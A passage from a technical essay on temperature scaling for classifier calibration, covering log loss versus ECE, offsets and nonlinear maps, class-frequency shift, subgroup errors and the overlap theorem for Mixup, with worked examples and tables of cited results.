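This can easily happen to an accurate model. A classifier with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 validation examples, but only about a 0.004% chance on 1,000. Mattei and Loureiro point out that certainty is correct if the inputs fully determine the classes and the network has learned the rule, but they think a small validation set is the more realistic explanation. The mistake would barely raise ECE. A model that is certain of every prediction and right 99% of the time has an ECE of only 0.01, but a single error makes its log loss infinite.

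Berta and colleagues guard against this with a form of Laplace smoothing, a standard way to keep estimated probabilities away from zero. They mix the scaled probabilities with a uniform distribution:

N/(N + 1) × scaled probabilities + 1/(N + 1) × uniform probabilities

where N is the number of validation examples. In the model with a logit gap of 4 and 100 validation examples, all classified correctly, the confidence becomes 99.5% instead of 100%. The cap weakens as N grows, which makes sense, since a long run without errors is better evidence than a short one. In their tests, smoothing brought a small benefit in log loss.

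The other remedy, requiring T to be at least 1, leaves the confidence at 98.2% in the same example, but it prevents the correction that underconfident networks such as ConvNeXt need. Smoothing allows that correction and does almost no harm when the validation set is large, so it seems the better default.

Wider limits on T prevent only the most extreme results. For questions with eleven or more options, Laya's stored temperature is 0.1006, which the software raises to its minimum of 0.5. Khan and Misri found that a temperature of about 2.1 suited their data. At 0.5, the model's average confidence on these questions was 94.7%, while its accuracy was 72.2%. A validation set with very few errors would produce a stored value near 0.1, but Khan and Misri do not establish where this one came from. In 25 of the 30 retrained versions they examined, the stored temperature for multiple-choice questions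 was exactly 5, the upper limit. A value at the edge of the permitted range reflects the limit more than the data, and engineers should treat it as a warning.

Rounding can distort the fit as well. Khan and Misri had only probabilities rounded to four decimals, and almost every question with many options had at least one option at exactly zero, which has no logarithm. Replacing the zeros with 0.000000001 gave a fitted temperature of 4.20, while 0.000001 gave 2.84 and 0.00005 gave 2.25. The average ECE after correction barely changed, because each temperature was fitted to the logits that its own replacement value produced. But a temperature fitted to one version of a model's outputs may be badly wrong for another, including the raw logits from which the probabilities came.

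### Which error the temperature should minimise

Even a perfect search on unlimited data from the right distribution returns the temperature with the lowest log loss, which need not have the lowest ECE. For two classes the reason is easy to see. If the predicted class leads by a logit gap g, the slope of an example's loss is

g × (confidence − 1) if the prediction is right, and g × confidence if it is wrong

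The fitted temperature makes average confidence match average accuracy when each prediction is weighted by its logit gap. ECE weights all predictions equally and takes the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

In the model where every gap is 4, the weights are all the same, and log loss and ECE are both lowest at T = 1.82. In a second model, half the inputs have a gap of 4, again with 90% accuracy, and the other half have a gap of 1 and 73.1% accuracy, which matches their unscaled confidence. Log loss is now lowest at T = 1.63, where the stated confidences are 92.1% and 64.9%, while ECE is lowest at T = 1. Scaling by 1.63 cuts the calibration error measured by log loss by about four fifths, from 0.047 to 0.009, but raises the ECE from 0.041 to 0.052. Log loss penalises unwarranted near-certainty heavily, so the fit corrects most of the overconfidence on the first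 half even though this makes the second half underconfident.

If some temperature made all the probabilities right, it would both minimise log loss and bring ECE to zero. So if different temperatures minimise the two measures, it is a sign that no single temperature fits the whole distribution.

On standard image networks the disagreement is usually small. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) reports both temperatures for six networks:

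| Dataset and network | T with lowest log loss | T with lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 34 | 1.715 | 1.802 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 50 | 1.683 | 1.761 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 50 | 1.438 | 1.524 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet 121 | 1.380 | 1.469 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 1.207 | 1.227 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet 121 | 1.054 | 1.024 |

The differences range from about 2% to 6%. That is comparable to the sampling error from 1,000 examples in the logit-gap model and far smaller than the effect of the shifts considered in that model.

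The choice of objective matters more for a network that is already well calibrated, because a small error can outweigh the small possible gain. In *On-manifold Adversarial Data Augmentation Improves Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), minimising log loss gave a temperature of 0.952 for such a network on CIFAR-100, and a variant of ECE got worse. That temperature did not minimise the variant on the validation set either, so shift and bad luck in sampling cannot fully explain the result.

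*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) describes a larger conflict between log loss and ECE. A small network learned to set a separate temperature for each ImageNet photograph by minimising log loss. Log loss fell throughout 80 passes through the data, but ECE began to rise after the thirtieth. By the end, log loss was 15% lower than at the thirtieth pass and ECE was 8% higher. The paper concludes that training should target calibration error directly. However, the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary temperature scaling, because setting a different temperature for each input gives much more freedom to reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

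Searching for the temperature with the lowest ECE is difficult because ECE estimates are very noisy. Wang (2026) proves in *The Verification Tax* that, in the worst case, no method can estimate calibration error to within much less than (Lε/m)^(1/3), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the model's error rate, m is the number of test examples, and L limits how quickly the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. For a CIFAR-100 network with a 28% error rate, 10,000 test images and L = 1, this is about 0.03, whereas Guo and colleagues reported an ECE of about 0.012 after temperature scaling. The bound is pessimistic when the miscalibration follows a simple curve with few parameters, which can be estimated accurately from far fewer examples. Still, differences in measured ECE between neighbouring temperatures will often be noise.

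### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, proposed a different way to choose the single temperature T. They adjust T until the model's average confidence on the validation set equals its accuracy there. Average confidence falls steadily from 1 towards 1/K as T rises, so there is exactly one solution if the accuracy is strictly between 1/K and 1, and bisection finds it. The method needs to know only whether each prediction was right, not which class was correct.

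The justification for expectation consistency comes from Bayesian statistics. If a forecaster knows how the data arise and averages correctly over everything still unknown, their average confidence equals the expected accuracy. Clarté and colleagues impose this equality, which physicists call the Nishimori condition, on a network that would not otherwise satisfy it. Minimising log loss, by contrast, amounts to assuming that a softmax with the right temperature generated the labels. Mattei and Loureiro describe both procedures as choosing T so that some average agrees with its expected value. That average is the log loss in ordinary fitting and the accuracy in expectation consistency.

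Clarté and colleagues compared log loss and expectation consistency on eight image networks and found that the two methods gave nearly the same temperatures. The largest difference was for a VGG19 network on CIFAR-100, where log loss gave 2.14 and expectation consistency gave 2.28. The network's ECE fell from 19.9% to 5.3% with log loss and to 4.8% with expectation consistency. Expectation consistency had a lower ECE on six of the networks, by at most half a percentage point, and an equal ECE on the other two. The Brier scores were almost identical. For the one network whose ECE they plotted against temperature, neither method came close to the minimum. They did not regard that as a failure, because ECE is not a proper score.

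The differences were larger in a theoretical model where a chosen function generated the labels. When that function was a logistic curve, as logistic regression assumes, the two methods had nearly the same ECE. When it was a step function, the temperatures differed by around 30% with plenty of training data, and expectation consistency had the lower ECE. Expectation consistency therefore offers some protection when the softmax assumption fails, although the results on real networks suggest that the benefit is usually slight.

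Expectation consistency does not help with the other sources of error. It still estimates accuracy from a finite validation set, and if that set contains no errors, the average confidence must reach 1, which again drives T to zero. In the model where every logit gap is 4, it also gives T = 1.82, and a change in test accuracy harms its calibration just as much.

Its condition is also weaker than calibration. In the example with two kinds of input, it gives T = 1.34, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 81.6%. The confidence is then about five percentage points too high on the half of the inputs that needs T = 1.82 and about five points too low on the half that needs T = 1, and no single temperature corrects both.

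## The view that one scalar has the wrong shape

Using the best temperature for the test data would avoid every error described in the last section, but the probabilities could still be wrong, because the correction a model needs may not be division by any number. Giovannotti and Gammerman raise this as a separate objection. They say that because temperature scaling is a linear transformation of the logits, there is an inherent limit on how much it can improve calibration, "especially if the model's initial calibration is poor". The limit is real, but how poor the initial calibration is matters very little.

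### What a single slope rules out

With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, x. This difference is the model's log-odds for the first ("positive") class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for that class. Temperature scaling replaces x with x/T, so on a graph of the true log-odds against x, it can fit only a rising straight line through the origin. Changing T changes the line's slope, but it cannot shift the line up or down or bend it.

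Because the line passes through the origin, a 50% prediction stays at 50% at every temperature. If a model assigns 50% to a group of patients of whom 10% have the disease, no temperature will correct those predictions. Changing the temperature also can't move a prediction from one side of 50% to the other. With more than two classes, any two classes that the model rates equally likely stay equally likely.

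This literature uses "linear" in two senses. Mattei and Loureiro's uniqueness theorem concerns linear maps in a broad sense that includes offsets. Berta and colleagues use the word more narrowly, calling x/T linear and x/T + c affine, and the objection here is to linearity in this narrower sense.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the main limitation of a single temperature as the assumption that miscalibration is uniform across the confidence range. This is right only if miscalibration is measured in log-odds. At T = 2, a confidence of 60% becomes 55%, 90% becomes 75%, 99% becomes 91% and 99.9% becomes 97%, reductions of about 5, 15, 8 and 3 percentage points. Temperature scaling can fully correct a model with this uneven pattern of overconfidence. It cannot correct a model that is ten percentage points too confident at every level, because that model's 60% predictions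 are right half the time and no finite temperature turns 60% into 50%.

Medical statisticians routinely estimate the offset that temperature scaling leaves out. They fit

true log-odds = α + β × predicted log-odds

to new patients. As *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* explains, an α above 0 suggests that the model underestimates risk overall, while β is the slope from Cox's test. Temperature scaling is this equation with α fixed at 0. Clinicians also use its mirror image: *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* describes a method that fixes β at 1 and adjusts only α.

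Some errors are nearly all offset. The UB-ROSC score estimates the chance that a patient's heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. *Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* reports an intercept of 0.71 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.05) and a slope of 0.90 (0.62 to 1.18) for patients in that Taiwanese city. The slope may well be right already, but the true odds were about twice the predicted odds. If the slope is exactly 1, predictions of 10%, 20% and 40% should have been 18%, 34% and 58%. Correcting the first would take a temperature of 1.48 and correcting the second would take 2.05, but no temperature could correct the third.

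### The true log-odds when logits are Gaussian

Berta and colleagues ask what the right correction would be in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose x is normally distributed within each class, with mean m₊ and variance s₊² among the positives and mean m₋ and variance s₋² among the negatives. This happens, for instance, when a logistic regression is applied to features that are Gaussian within each class, because a weighted sum of Gaussian features is also Gaussian. Let f₊ and f₋ be the class frequencies.

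By Bayes' theorem, the true odds at x are the ratio of the class frequencies multiplied by the ratio of the two densities at x. Each density is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/(2s²))/s, so taking logarithms gives

true log-odds = log(f₊/f₋) + log(s₋/s₊) + (x − m₋)²/(2s₋²) − (x − m₊)²/(2s₊²)

Multiplying out the squares turns this into ax² + bx + c, where

a = 1/(2s₋²) − 1/(2s₊²)

b = m₊/s₊² − m₋/s₋²

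c = log(f₊s₋/(f₋s₊)) + m₋²/(2s₋²) − m₊²/(2s₊²)

Temperature scaling supplies only the middle term, with T = 1/b, so it is exact only if a and c are both zero. For a to be zero, the logits must have the same variance in both classes. For c to be zero as well, the effects of the means and the class frequencies must cancel. If the classes are equally common, this means the two means must lie at equal distances on either side of zero.

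Here are four cases with equally common classes.

| Logits of positives | Logits of negatives | True log-odds | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 2, variance 4 | mean −2, variance 4 | x | nothing |
| mean 2, variance 8 | mean −2, variance 8 | 0.5x | T = 2 |
| mean 3, variance 4 | mean −1, variance 4 | x − 1 | an offset |
| mean 2, variance 8 | mean −2, variance 4 | 0.0625x² + 0.75x − 0.097 | a bend and a small offset |

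In the third case, the slope is already right, but a 50% prediction should be 27%. In the fourth, the model is 98.2% confident at both x = 4 and x = −4, but its positive predictions there are right 98.0% of the time and its negative ones 89.1%. The positive predictions would need a temperature of 1.02 and the negative ones 1.91.

In the fourth case, the parabola reaches its lowest point at x = −6, and below that a more negative logit means a higher chance of a positive. This happens because the positives are more widely scattered, so they make up most of the extreme values on both sides. The correct map therefore falls and then rises, giving some pairs of different logits the same probability. Berta and colleagues prove that the output is still calibrated. Merging such pairs adds no refinement error either, because the merged groups have the same true frequency.

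Platt's method keeps a slope and an offset and drops only the squared term. Silva Filho and colleagues derive the same S-shaped curve by assuming that the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal variances. The curve's midpoint lies halfway between the two class means, and its slope is the difference between the means divided by the variance. Temperature scaling can adjust the slope but keeps the midpoint at zero.

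They also recommend a three-parameter map, beta calibration, which models the scores within each class with beta distributions:

new log-odds = u ln p − v ln(1 − p) + w

This is temperature scaling when u = v = 1/T and w = 0. Otherwise, u acts as the slope for confident negative predictions, where ln(1 − p) is close to zero, and v acts as the slope for confident positive ones. This kind of map could treat the two sides of the fourth case differently without a squared term.

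For more than two classes, let x be the vector of logits after subtracting their average, which the softmax ignores. If x is Gaussian within each class i, with mean mᵢ, covariance matrix Sᵢ and frequency fᵢ, then the true probabilities are the softmax of the scores

−½ xᵀSᵢ⁺x + mᵢᵀSᵢ⁺x + Cᵢ

where Cᵢ = log fᵢ − ½ log|Sᵢ|₊ − ½ mᵢᵀSᵢ⁺mᵢ. The plus signs mark a generalised inverse and determinant, which are necessary because the centred logits always sum to zero. If all classes have the same covariance matrix, the quadratic term is the same for each and cancels in the softmax, which leaves matrix scaling. A single temperature needs much more symmetry. It is enough, for example, that the classes are equally common, that the logits scatter equally in every direction and by the same amount for every class, and that membership of a class raises that class's own average logit by the same amount each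 time.

A general quadratic map for K classes has K³ + K² + K parameters, or 1,110 for ten classes and just over a million for a hundred. Berta and colleagues didn't try to fit the general map, but they did fit the two-class version, which has only three parameters. On their tabular datasets it beat both temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset.

The derivation proves that temperature scaling is not exact in general, even for very tidy data. It doesn't show how large the remaining error is on real data, where logits are not Gaussian. Berta and colleagues note that a logistic map can also be exact for many non-Gaussian distributions, and they see no reason why c should be zero in practice. For neural networks, one possible reason is Guo and colleagues' suggestion that late training inflates all the logits together. Whether one scalar has the right shape therefore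 depends largely on what training does to the logits, which cannot be derived algebraically.

### The size and the shape of an error

We can also use the formula to test the claim that the limit matters most when the initial calibration is poor. Suppose a model's logits are all five times too large. Half its cases have a logit of 2.5 and true log-odds of 0.5, and the other half have a logit of 5 and true log-odds of 1. The model's predicted probabilities are 92.4% and 99.3%, but the true probabilities are 62.2% and 73.1%. Its calibration is very poor, with an ECE of 0.282 and a log loss of 1.187. Dividing the logits by 5 reduces ECE to zero and log loss to 0.623, all of which is refinement error.

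A second hypothetical model starts with a third of that ECE. Half its cases have a logit of 1 and true log-odds of 1.5. The other half have a logit of 4 and true log-odds of 2. The positive class therefore occurs in 81.8% of the first half and 88.1% of the second.

| Correction | Stated probability, logit 1 | Stated probability, logit 4 | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 98.2% | 0.495 | 0.272 | 0.094 |
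| T = 1.61 (lowest log loss) | 65.0% | 92.3% | 0.460 | 0.284 | 0.105 |
| T = 0.70 (lowest Brier score) | 80.7% | 99.7% | 0.580 | 0.268 | 0.063 |
| 1.333 + 0.167x | 81.8% | 88.1% | 0.420 | 0.254 | 0 |

The predictions are underconfident in the first half, where T = 0.67 would calibrate them, and overconfident in the second, where T = 2 would. Fitting a single temperature by log loss gives about 1.61, which lowers confidence in both halves. This greatly improves calibration in the second half but worsens it in the first. Overall, the fitted temperature removes slightly under half of the calibration error measured by log loss, while ECE rises.

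As in the last section, the fitted temperature lowers log loss and raises ECE, but here it also worsens the Brier score, which is a proper score. The temperature with the lowest Brier score is about 0.70, which raises confidence, whereas the log-loss fit lowers it. Fitting to two different proper scores can thus change confidence in opposite directions when no temperature gives a correction of the right shape.

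The last row of the table adds an offset and removes all the calibration error. This is guaranteed because a straight line with a free slope and offset can pass through any two points. If a third group were off that line, the map would also need a bend.

Temperature scaling may therefore remove all of a large calibration error but little of a modest one. An engineer can't tell from a model's initial ECE how much error will remain, although a badly calibrated model has more error that could be of a kind that a temperature can't correct, and on average it may be left with more after scaling. For two classes, fitting α and β together is a better guide, because an α clearly different from zero means that a temperature alone will leave some error.

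### Classes that err in opposite directions

The offset corrects for a model that favours one class over another. For example, a classifier might be 90% confident in every prediction and predict "cat" and "dog" equally often, but be right on 95% of its cat predictions and 80% of its dog predictions. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%, so a fitted temperature of about 1.13 lowers every confidence to 87.5%. Top-class ECE, the most common measure of calibration, is then zero, even though confidence is 7.5 points too low for cat predictions and 7.5 points too high for dog predictions. A slope of 0.985 with an offset of 0.78 towards cat would correct both, so the error is almost entirely one of offset.

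Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that temperature scaling left systematic bias in the class probabilities of image networks. After scaling, the average predicted probabilities over CIFAR-10 test images differed systematically from the true proportions of the ten classes, although the test and validation images came from the same distribution. They also tried three richer maps: one with a separate multiplier for each class, one with a single temperature and a separate offset for each class, and vector scaling, which has both a multiplier and an offset for each class. The two maps with offsets had much less bias, but multipliers alone did not bring a comparable improvement.

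The reason is visible in the fitting condition. If a map adds an offset bₖ to the logit of class k, the slope of the validation loss with respect to bₖ is

average predicted probability of class k − frequency of class k

At the minimum this is zero for every class, so the average predictions must match the class proportions in the validation set. Temperature scaling imposes only one condition, on the average logit of the true label, which doesn't require the proportions to match. Per-class multipliers impose K conditions, but these apply to probability-weighted logits and don't guarantee matching proportions either.

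Alexandari and colleagues use the name "bias-corrected temperature scaling" for the map with one temperature and K offsets. For two classes, it is the same as Platt's method. Vector scaling replaces the single temperature with a separate scale for each class. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, presents vector scaling as the remedy for class-dependent miscalibration that a single temperature does not correct. Either map may change some predicted classes.

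*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) avoids this by fitting a separate temperature for each class, so that average confidence matches accuracy for that class. It then divides all of an input's logits by the temperature of the predicted class, which keeps the logits in the same order. In the cat and dog example, the cat predictions would get T = 0.75 and the dog predictions T = 1.58, which would correct the average confidence for both. But a 50% prediction would stay at 50%, because every temperature has the same fixed point.

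The problem is starker in image models that can take on new classes after training. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, classifies images by comparing them with written labels, so users can add a class by writing its name. Researchers often fine-tune it on a few examples of some "base" classes and then use it on others too. *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the fine-tuned models tended to be underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones. In one test on ImageNet, a temperature fitted on the base classes cut ECE on those classes from 4.82% to 1.94% but raised it on new classes from 1.59% to 3.90%.

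The failure on new classes is partly due to unrepresentative validation data. But adding examples of the new classes would not have resolved the conflict, because a temperature that raises confidence for one set of classes also raises it for the other. Which classes are miscalibrated, and in which direction, depends on the fine-tuning method. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that, on photographs of cars, the CoOp method left the base classes well calibrated and the new ones overconfident, while KgCoOp left the new classes well calibrated and the base ones underconfident. The original CLIP was almost perfectly calibrated on both, so the fine-tuning created the difference.

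### A change in class frequencies

An offset is also needed when the classes become more or less common after validation. Suppose a disease spreads but its symptoms stay the same, so the inputs within each class look as they did before. In the Gaussian formula, only log(f₊/f₋) changes, and it appears only in c, so a and b stay the same. A temperature that was exactly right before the outbreak still gives the right slope, but the correction now also needs an offset.

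For any number of classes, the correction multiplies each calibrated probability by the ratio of the new class frequency to the old one and rescales the results to sum to one. In terms of logits, it is

new logit of class k = zₖ/T + log(new frequency of k / old frequency of k)

Silva Filho and colleagues describe a model trained on equally common classes and used where positives are four times as common as negatives. The offset is log 4, or 1.39. A stated 50% should now be 80%, and a stated 20% should be 50%, so they advise lowering the threshold for a positive decision to 0.2.

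No single new temperature can reproduce this, because different predictions need different temperatures. A stated 95% should become 98.7%, which requires T = 0.68, while a stated 5% should become 17.4%, which requires T = 1.89. The model is now underconfident when it predicts the class that has become more common and overconfident when it predicts the other. Refitting only the temperature on new labelled data gives a compromise between the two temperatures, however much data is used.

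Other work also distinguishes offset from slope. *Calibrating an Imperfect Auxiliary Predictor for Unobserved No-Purchase Choice* (2026), which concerns predictions of whether a shopper will leave without buying, treats a wrong base rate as a constant shift in log-odds and a wrong temperature as a uniform rescaling. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) argues more generally that post-hoc calibration can improve the original probabilities but does not adapt them to changed class frequencies.

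The two corrections also work best when calibration comes first. Multiplying by frequency ratios assumes that the probabilities were right before the change, so an error in the original class proportions carries over into the adjusted ones. Alexandari and colleagues therefore calibrate with offsets on the old data, then adjust for the new frequencies. That combination is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026).

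### Groups that the logits do not reveal

Offsets and nonlinear maps can correct errors that vary with the logits, but no map of the logits alone can fully correct errors that vary with something else, such as the subject of a question.

Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, measured errors of this kind in language models that choose from a list of options. They fitted one temperature per model on 1,993 validation questions and tested it on about 300,000 others from four fields. For their smallest model, the temperature was 1.108, with these effects on ECE:

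| Questions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Financial | 1.50% | 3.06% |

After the correction, the ECE on all questions together was 0.28%, lower than in any of the four fields, which makes the correction look more successful than it was. The model had been overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and, on average, neither over- nor underconfident on medical ones. The single temperature left it overconfident by 1.4 points on general questions and underconfident by 1.1 on medical ones. Medical questions outnumber general ones by about two to one in the test, so these opposite errors nearly cancel in the shared bins.

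The pattern did not hold for every model. For the middle-sized of the three models in this comparison, one temperature lowered ECE in all four fields, while for the largest it raised ECE only on financial questions, from 1.40% to 1.77%. The legal and financial subsets contain only a few thousand questions each, so small changes there may be noise. The medical subset is far too large for noise to explain its result, and medical ECE also rose for all three models in a second set that Yan and Guo trained. After scaling, these errors are all at most a few percentage points, which would be acceptable in many applications. Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE for each field and, where a question's field is known in advance, fitting a separate temperature for each field.

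Much larger opposing errors appear when people ask language models to state their confidence in words. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models stated these probabilities directly, but their log-odds can be rescaled in the same way as probabilities computed from logits. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems, while nearly all were underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. A temperature above 1 would reduce the average overconfidence but increase the underconfidence on the easier questions.

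One of their tests also shows the effect of the fixed point at 50%. The models estimated a person's age at death and gave a probability that the estimate was within a given number of years. In the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the stated probability averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. The usual remedy for overconfidence, a temperature above 1, would move 34.2% up towards 50%, further from the truth. Correcting overconfidence about an event that probably won't happen requires a temperature below 1 or an offset.

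Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, take the idea of groups to its limit and argue for giving every input its own temperature. They plotted how much each CIFAR-10 image contributed to the calibration error of a ResNet-50 and found that the contributions varied widely, with some positive and others negative. A single temperature above 1 lowers confidence in every prediction, including those that were already underconfident. They therefore trained a small network to choose a temperature for each image from the classifier's internal features.

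Their plot shows only that the error varies with confidence, because they estimated each image's error from the accuracy of the confidence bin it fell into. A nonlinear map could correct such an error without any information about the image itself.

The network they trained also does more than calibrate. Its training objective favours a temperature close to zero for every correct prediction and a very high one for every wrong prediction. If 80 of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence are right, they are perfectly calibrated as a group, but the objective still rewards the network for raising confidence in the 80 correct predictions and lowering it in the other 20, as far as the features allow. This reduces refinement error, which no function of the classifier's outputs alone can do.

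## The view that some models must be calibrated during training

A network that makes no errors on its training data has in effect memorised the labels. If some inputs could reasonably carry either of two labels, the network will be nearly certain of one when it should give both equal probability. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (ICLR 2024), Chidambaram and Ge argue that no temperature can correct this and that the model must be calibrated during training. Their theorem identifies a real limit under fairly strong assumptions, but their experiments are much weaker evidence because the temperatures used seem to have been far from the best ones.

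### Classes that overlap in pairs

Their simplest example places K classes on a line. The inputs of class 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of class 2 are spread evenly over an interval of the same length that starts slightly later, so the two intervals overlap by a length o. Classes 3 and 4 overlap in the same way far to the right, and so on. An input in an overlap is equally likely to belong to either class of its pair, so the correct prediction is 50% for each of those two classes and zero for the rest.

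The theorem then makes two assumptions about the network. The first is that, at every training example, the logit of the true class exceeds every other logit by more than log K, while the other logits stay within a constant of each other. Chidambaram and Ge call such a network an interpolator. The second is a regularity condition on a fair share of the training examples in each overlap. The logit of the example's own class must barely change within a distance of K/(4N) around the example, where N is the number of training examples. Many examples of class 1 have no example of class 2 within that distance, so a network can satisfy both assumptions at once.

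The temperature in the theorem is better than any that an engineer could fit. It minimises the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the scaled ones over the whole population, which requires knowing the true distribution. Sampling error, a poor search and distribution shift therefore play no part. Even so, with N much larger than K, the average divergence is very likely to be at least of the order of

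(o − 1/K) log K

Giving every class the probability 1/K also produces a divergence of order log K, so Chidambaram and Ge conclude that the scaled network is asymptotically no better than random. The bound shrinks as the classes overlap less, and it is uninformative when they don't overlap at all.

They extend the result to any number of dimensions, provided the classes are about equally common and a constant share of them each overlap with only a few others. Within each overlap, the inputs must be spread fairly evenly.

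### Why a higher temperature does not help

Some inputs lie where classes 1 and 2 overlap, right next to a training example of class 1. The network gives class 1 a high logit and all other classes roughly equal low ones, but half of these inputs belong to class 2. Lowering the temperature below 1 reduces the probability of class 2 further. Raising it takes probability away from class 1 but shares it among all the other classes, so class 2 still gets only about 1/K, where K is the number of classes. At any temperature, the log loss on the inputs that belong to class 2 is therefore at least about log K, whereas the correct prediction would have a loss of log 2.

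A simplified case can be solved exactly. Suppose that every input lies in an overlap and that the network always gives one class of the right pair a logit a and every other class a logit of 0. With t = a/T, the average log loss is

log(e^t + K − 1) − t/2

This is lowest when e^t = K − 1, where it equals log 2 + ½ log(K − 1). The excess over the correct prediction is therefore ½ log(K − 1).

| Classes | Probability of the pair's other class at the best T (truth: 50%) | Excess log loss at the best T | Excess log loss of uniform guessing |
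|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 1.10 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 3.45 | 6.21 |

"No better than random" therefore describes how fast the error grows with K. In this example, the best temperature always does better than guessing, and with 1,000 classes its excess loss is a little over half that of guessing. The limitation doesn't arise with two classes, because any probability taken from one class must go to the other.

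The best temperature in this example also gives the top class a confidence of exactly 50%, and the top class is right half the time. Top-class ECE is therefore zero, and the model fails only to be fully calibrated.

Nor does the theorem rule out every correction after training. A matrix that copies the logit of class 1 to class 2, and the reverse, would give both classes 50% in the simplified case. Matrix scaling could in principle learn this, although with many classes it would face the overfitting described earlier. (The divergence in the theorem also counts refinement error, which no calibration map can remove.)

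### Training on blended examples

Chidambaram and Ge study an alternative called Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of examples. It might add 70% of the pixel values of a cat photograph to 30% of those of a dog photograph and train the network to answer 70% cat and 30% dog. The proportions vary at random from pair to pair. Ordinary training specifies the network's answers only at the training examples, so the network can give fully confident answers everywhere else, while Mixup also specifies answers for points between the examples.

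Mixup helps where classes 1 and 2 overlap because many different blends of their examples land on the same point, some mostly of one class and some mostly of the other. The prediction that minimises the Mixup loss gives each class its average weight over all the blends that produce the point, so both classes keep a substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the average divergence then stays below a constant however many classes there are.

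A constant bound doesn't guarantee good calibration. The natural logarithm of 100 is only 4.6, so for realistic numbers of classes the comparison depends on constants that the theorem doesn't specify. The proof also requires the network not to be too certain at points that no blend reaches. In d dimensions, the proof uses blends of d + 1 examples at a time, which is impractical for photographs. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending pairs is enough in practice because real networks vary smoothly.

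### Do real networks meet the assumptions?

The theorem shows only that networks of the harmful kind exist. Evidence that training produces them comes from an earlier version of the work, *A Uniform Confidence Phenomenon in Deep Learning and its Implications for Calibration* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023). Chidambaram and Ge trained five kinds of image network on subsets of 5,000 images until the networks made no training errors. Around each training image they drew random points at increasing distances, up to half the distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The average probability of the original label stayed close to 1 for the first 20% to 30% of the distance to that other image. This held even on a version of CIFAR-10 with random labels, which the networks could only memorise. Networks trained with Mixup did not show the pattern.

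However, a random step away from a photograph mostly adds noise, and a real photograph of another class does not look like a noisy copy of the first. The near-certainty also did not extend to test images, although the average probability of the correct class was still between 0.9 and 1 for several networks.

The assumption about the remaining logits seems harder to defend outside the training set. On training images, the second-highest logit was near zero, as the theorem requires. But a network that has learned the resemblance between cats and dogs may well give "dog" the second-highest logit on an ambiguous photograph of a cat. A higher temperature would then move probability mainly to "dog", the most plausible alternative, and the bound would not apply.

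Chidambaram and Ge trained their networks without data augmentation or weight decay, two standard ways to reduce overfitting. They acknowledge that this probably explains why temperature scaling helped much less than it had for Guo and colleagues. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks had an ECE of 23% before scaling, about five times that of the 2017 ResNet.

### Log losses worse than guessing

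The experiments in the 2024 paper compare temperature scaling directly with Mixup. One set uses two Gaussian clouds in 300 dimensions, one for each class, with centres that move closer together. When the clouds overlapped heavily, the ordinarily trained network had log losses of 3.73 and 4.30 after temperature scaling.

Well-fitted temperatures could not have produced those numbers. As T grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches 1/K and the log loss approaches ln K on any data. For two classes that is 0.693, so a very large temperature would have cut the loss by more than four fifths. In the closest pair, the offset is 0.01 in each coordinate. If that is the whole difference between the centres, they lie only 0.17 standard deviations apart and even the best possible classifier would have a log loss of 0.689, so a very large temperature would have been almost ideal.

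The same check works on the image experiments, which used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs of SVHN. Chidambaram and Ge added label noise at rates of 25% and 50% to create overlap. The table gives log losses averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Label noise | Uniform guessing (ln K) | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, scaled | Mixup, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.30 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
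| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 2.30 | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2.30 | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 4.61 | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 4.61 | 6.97 | 6.38 | 2.98 |
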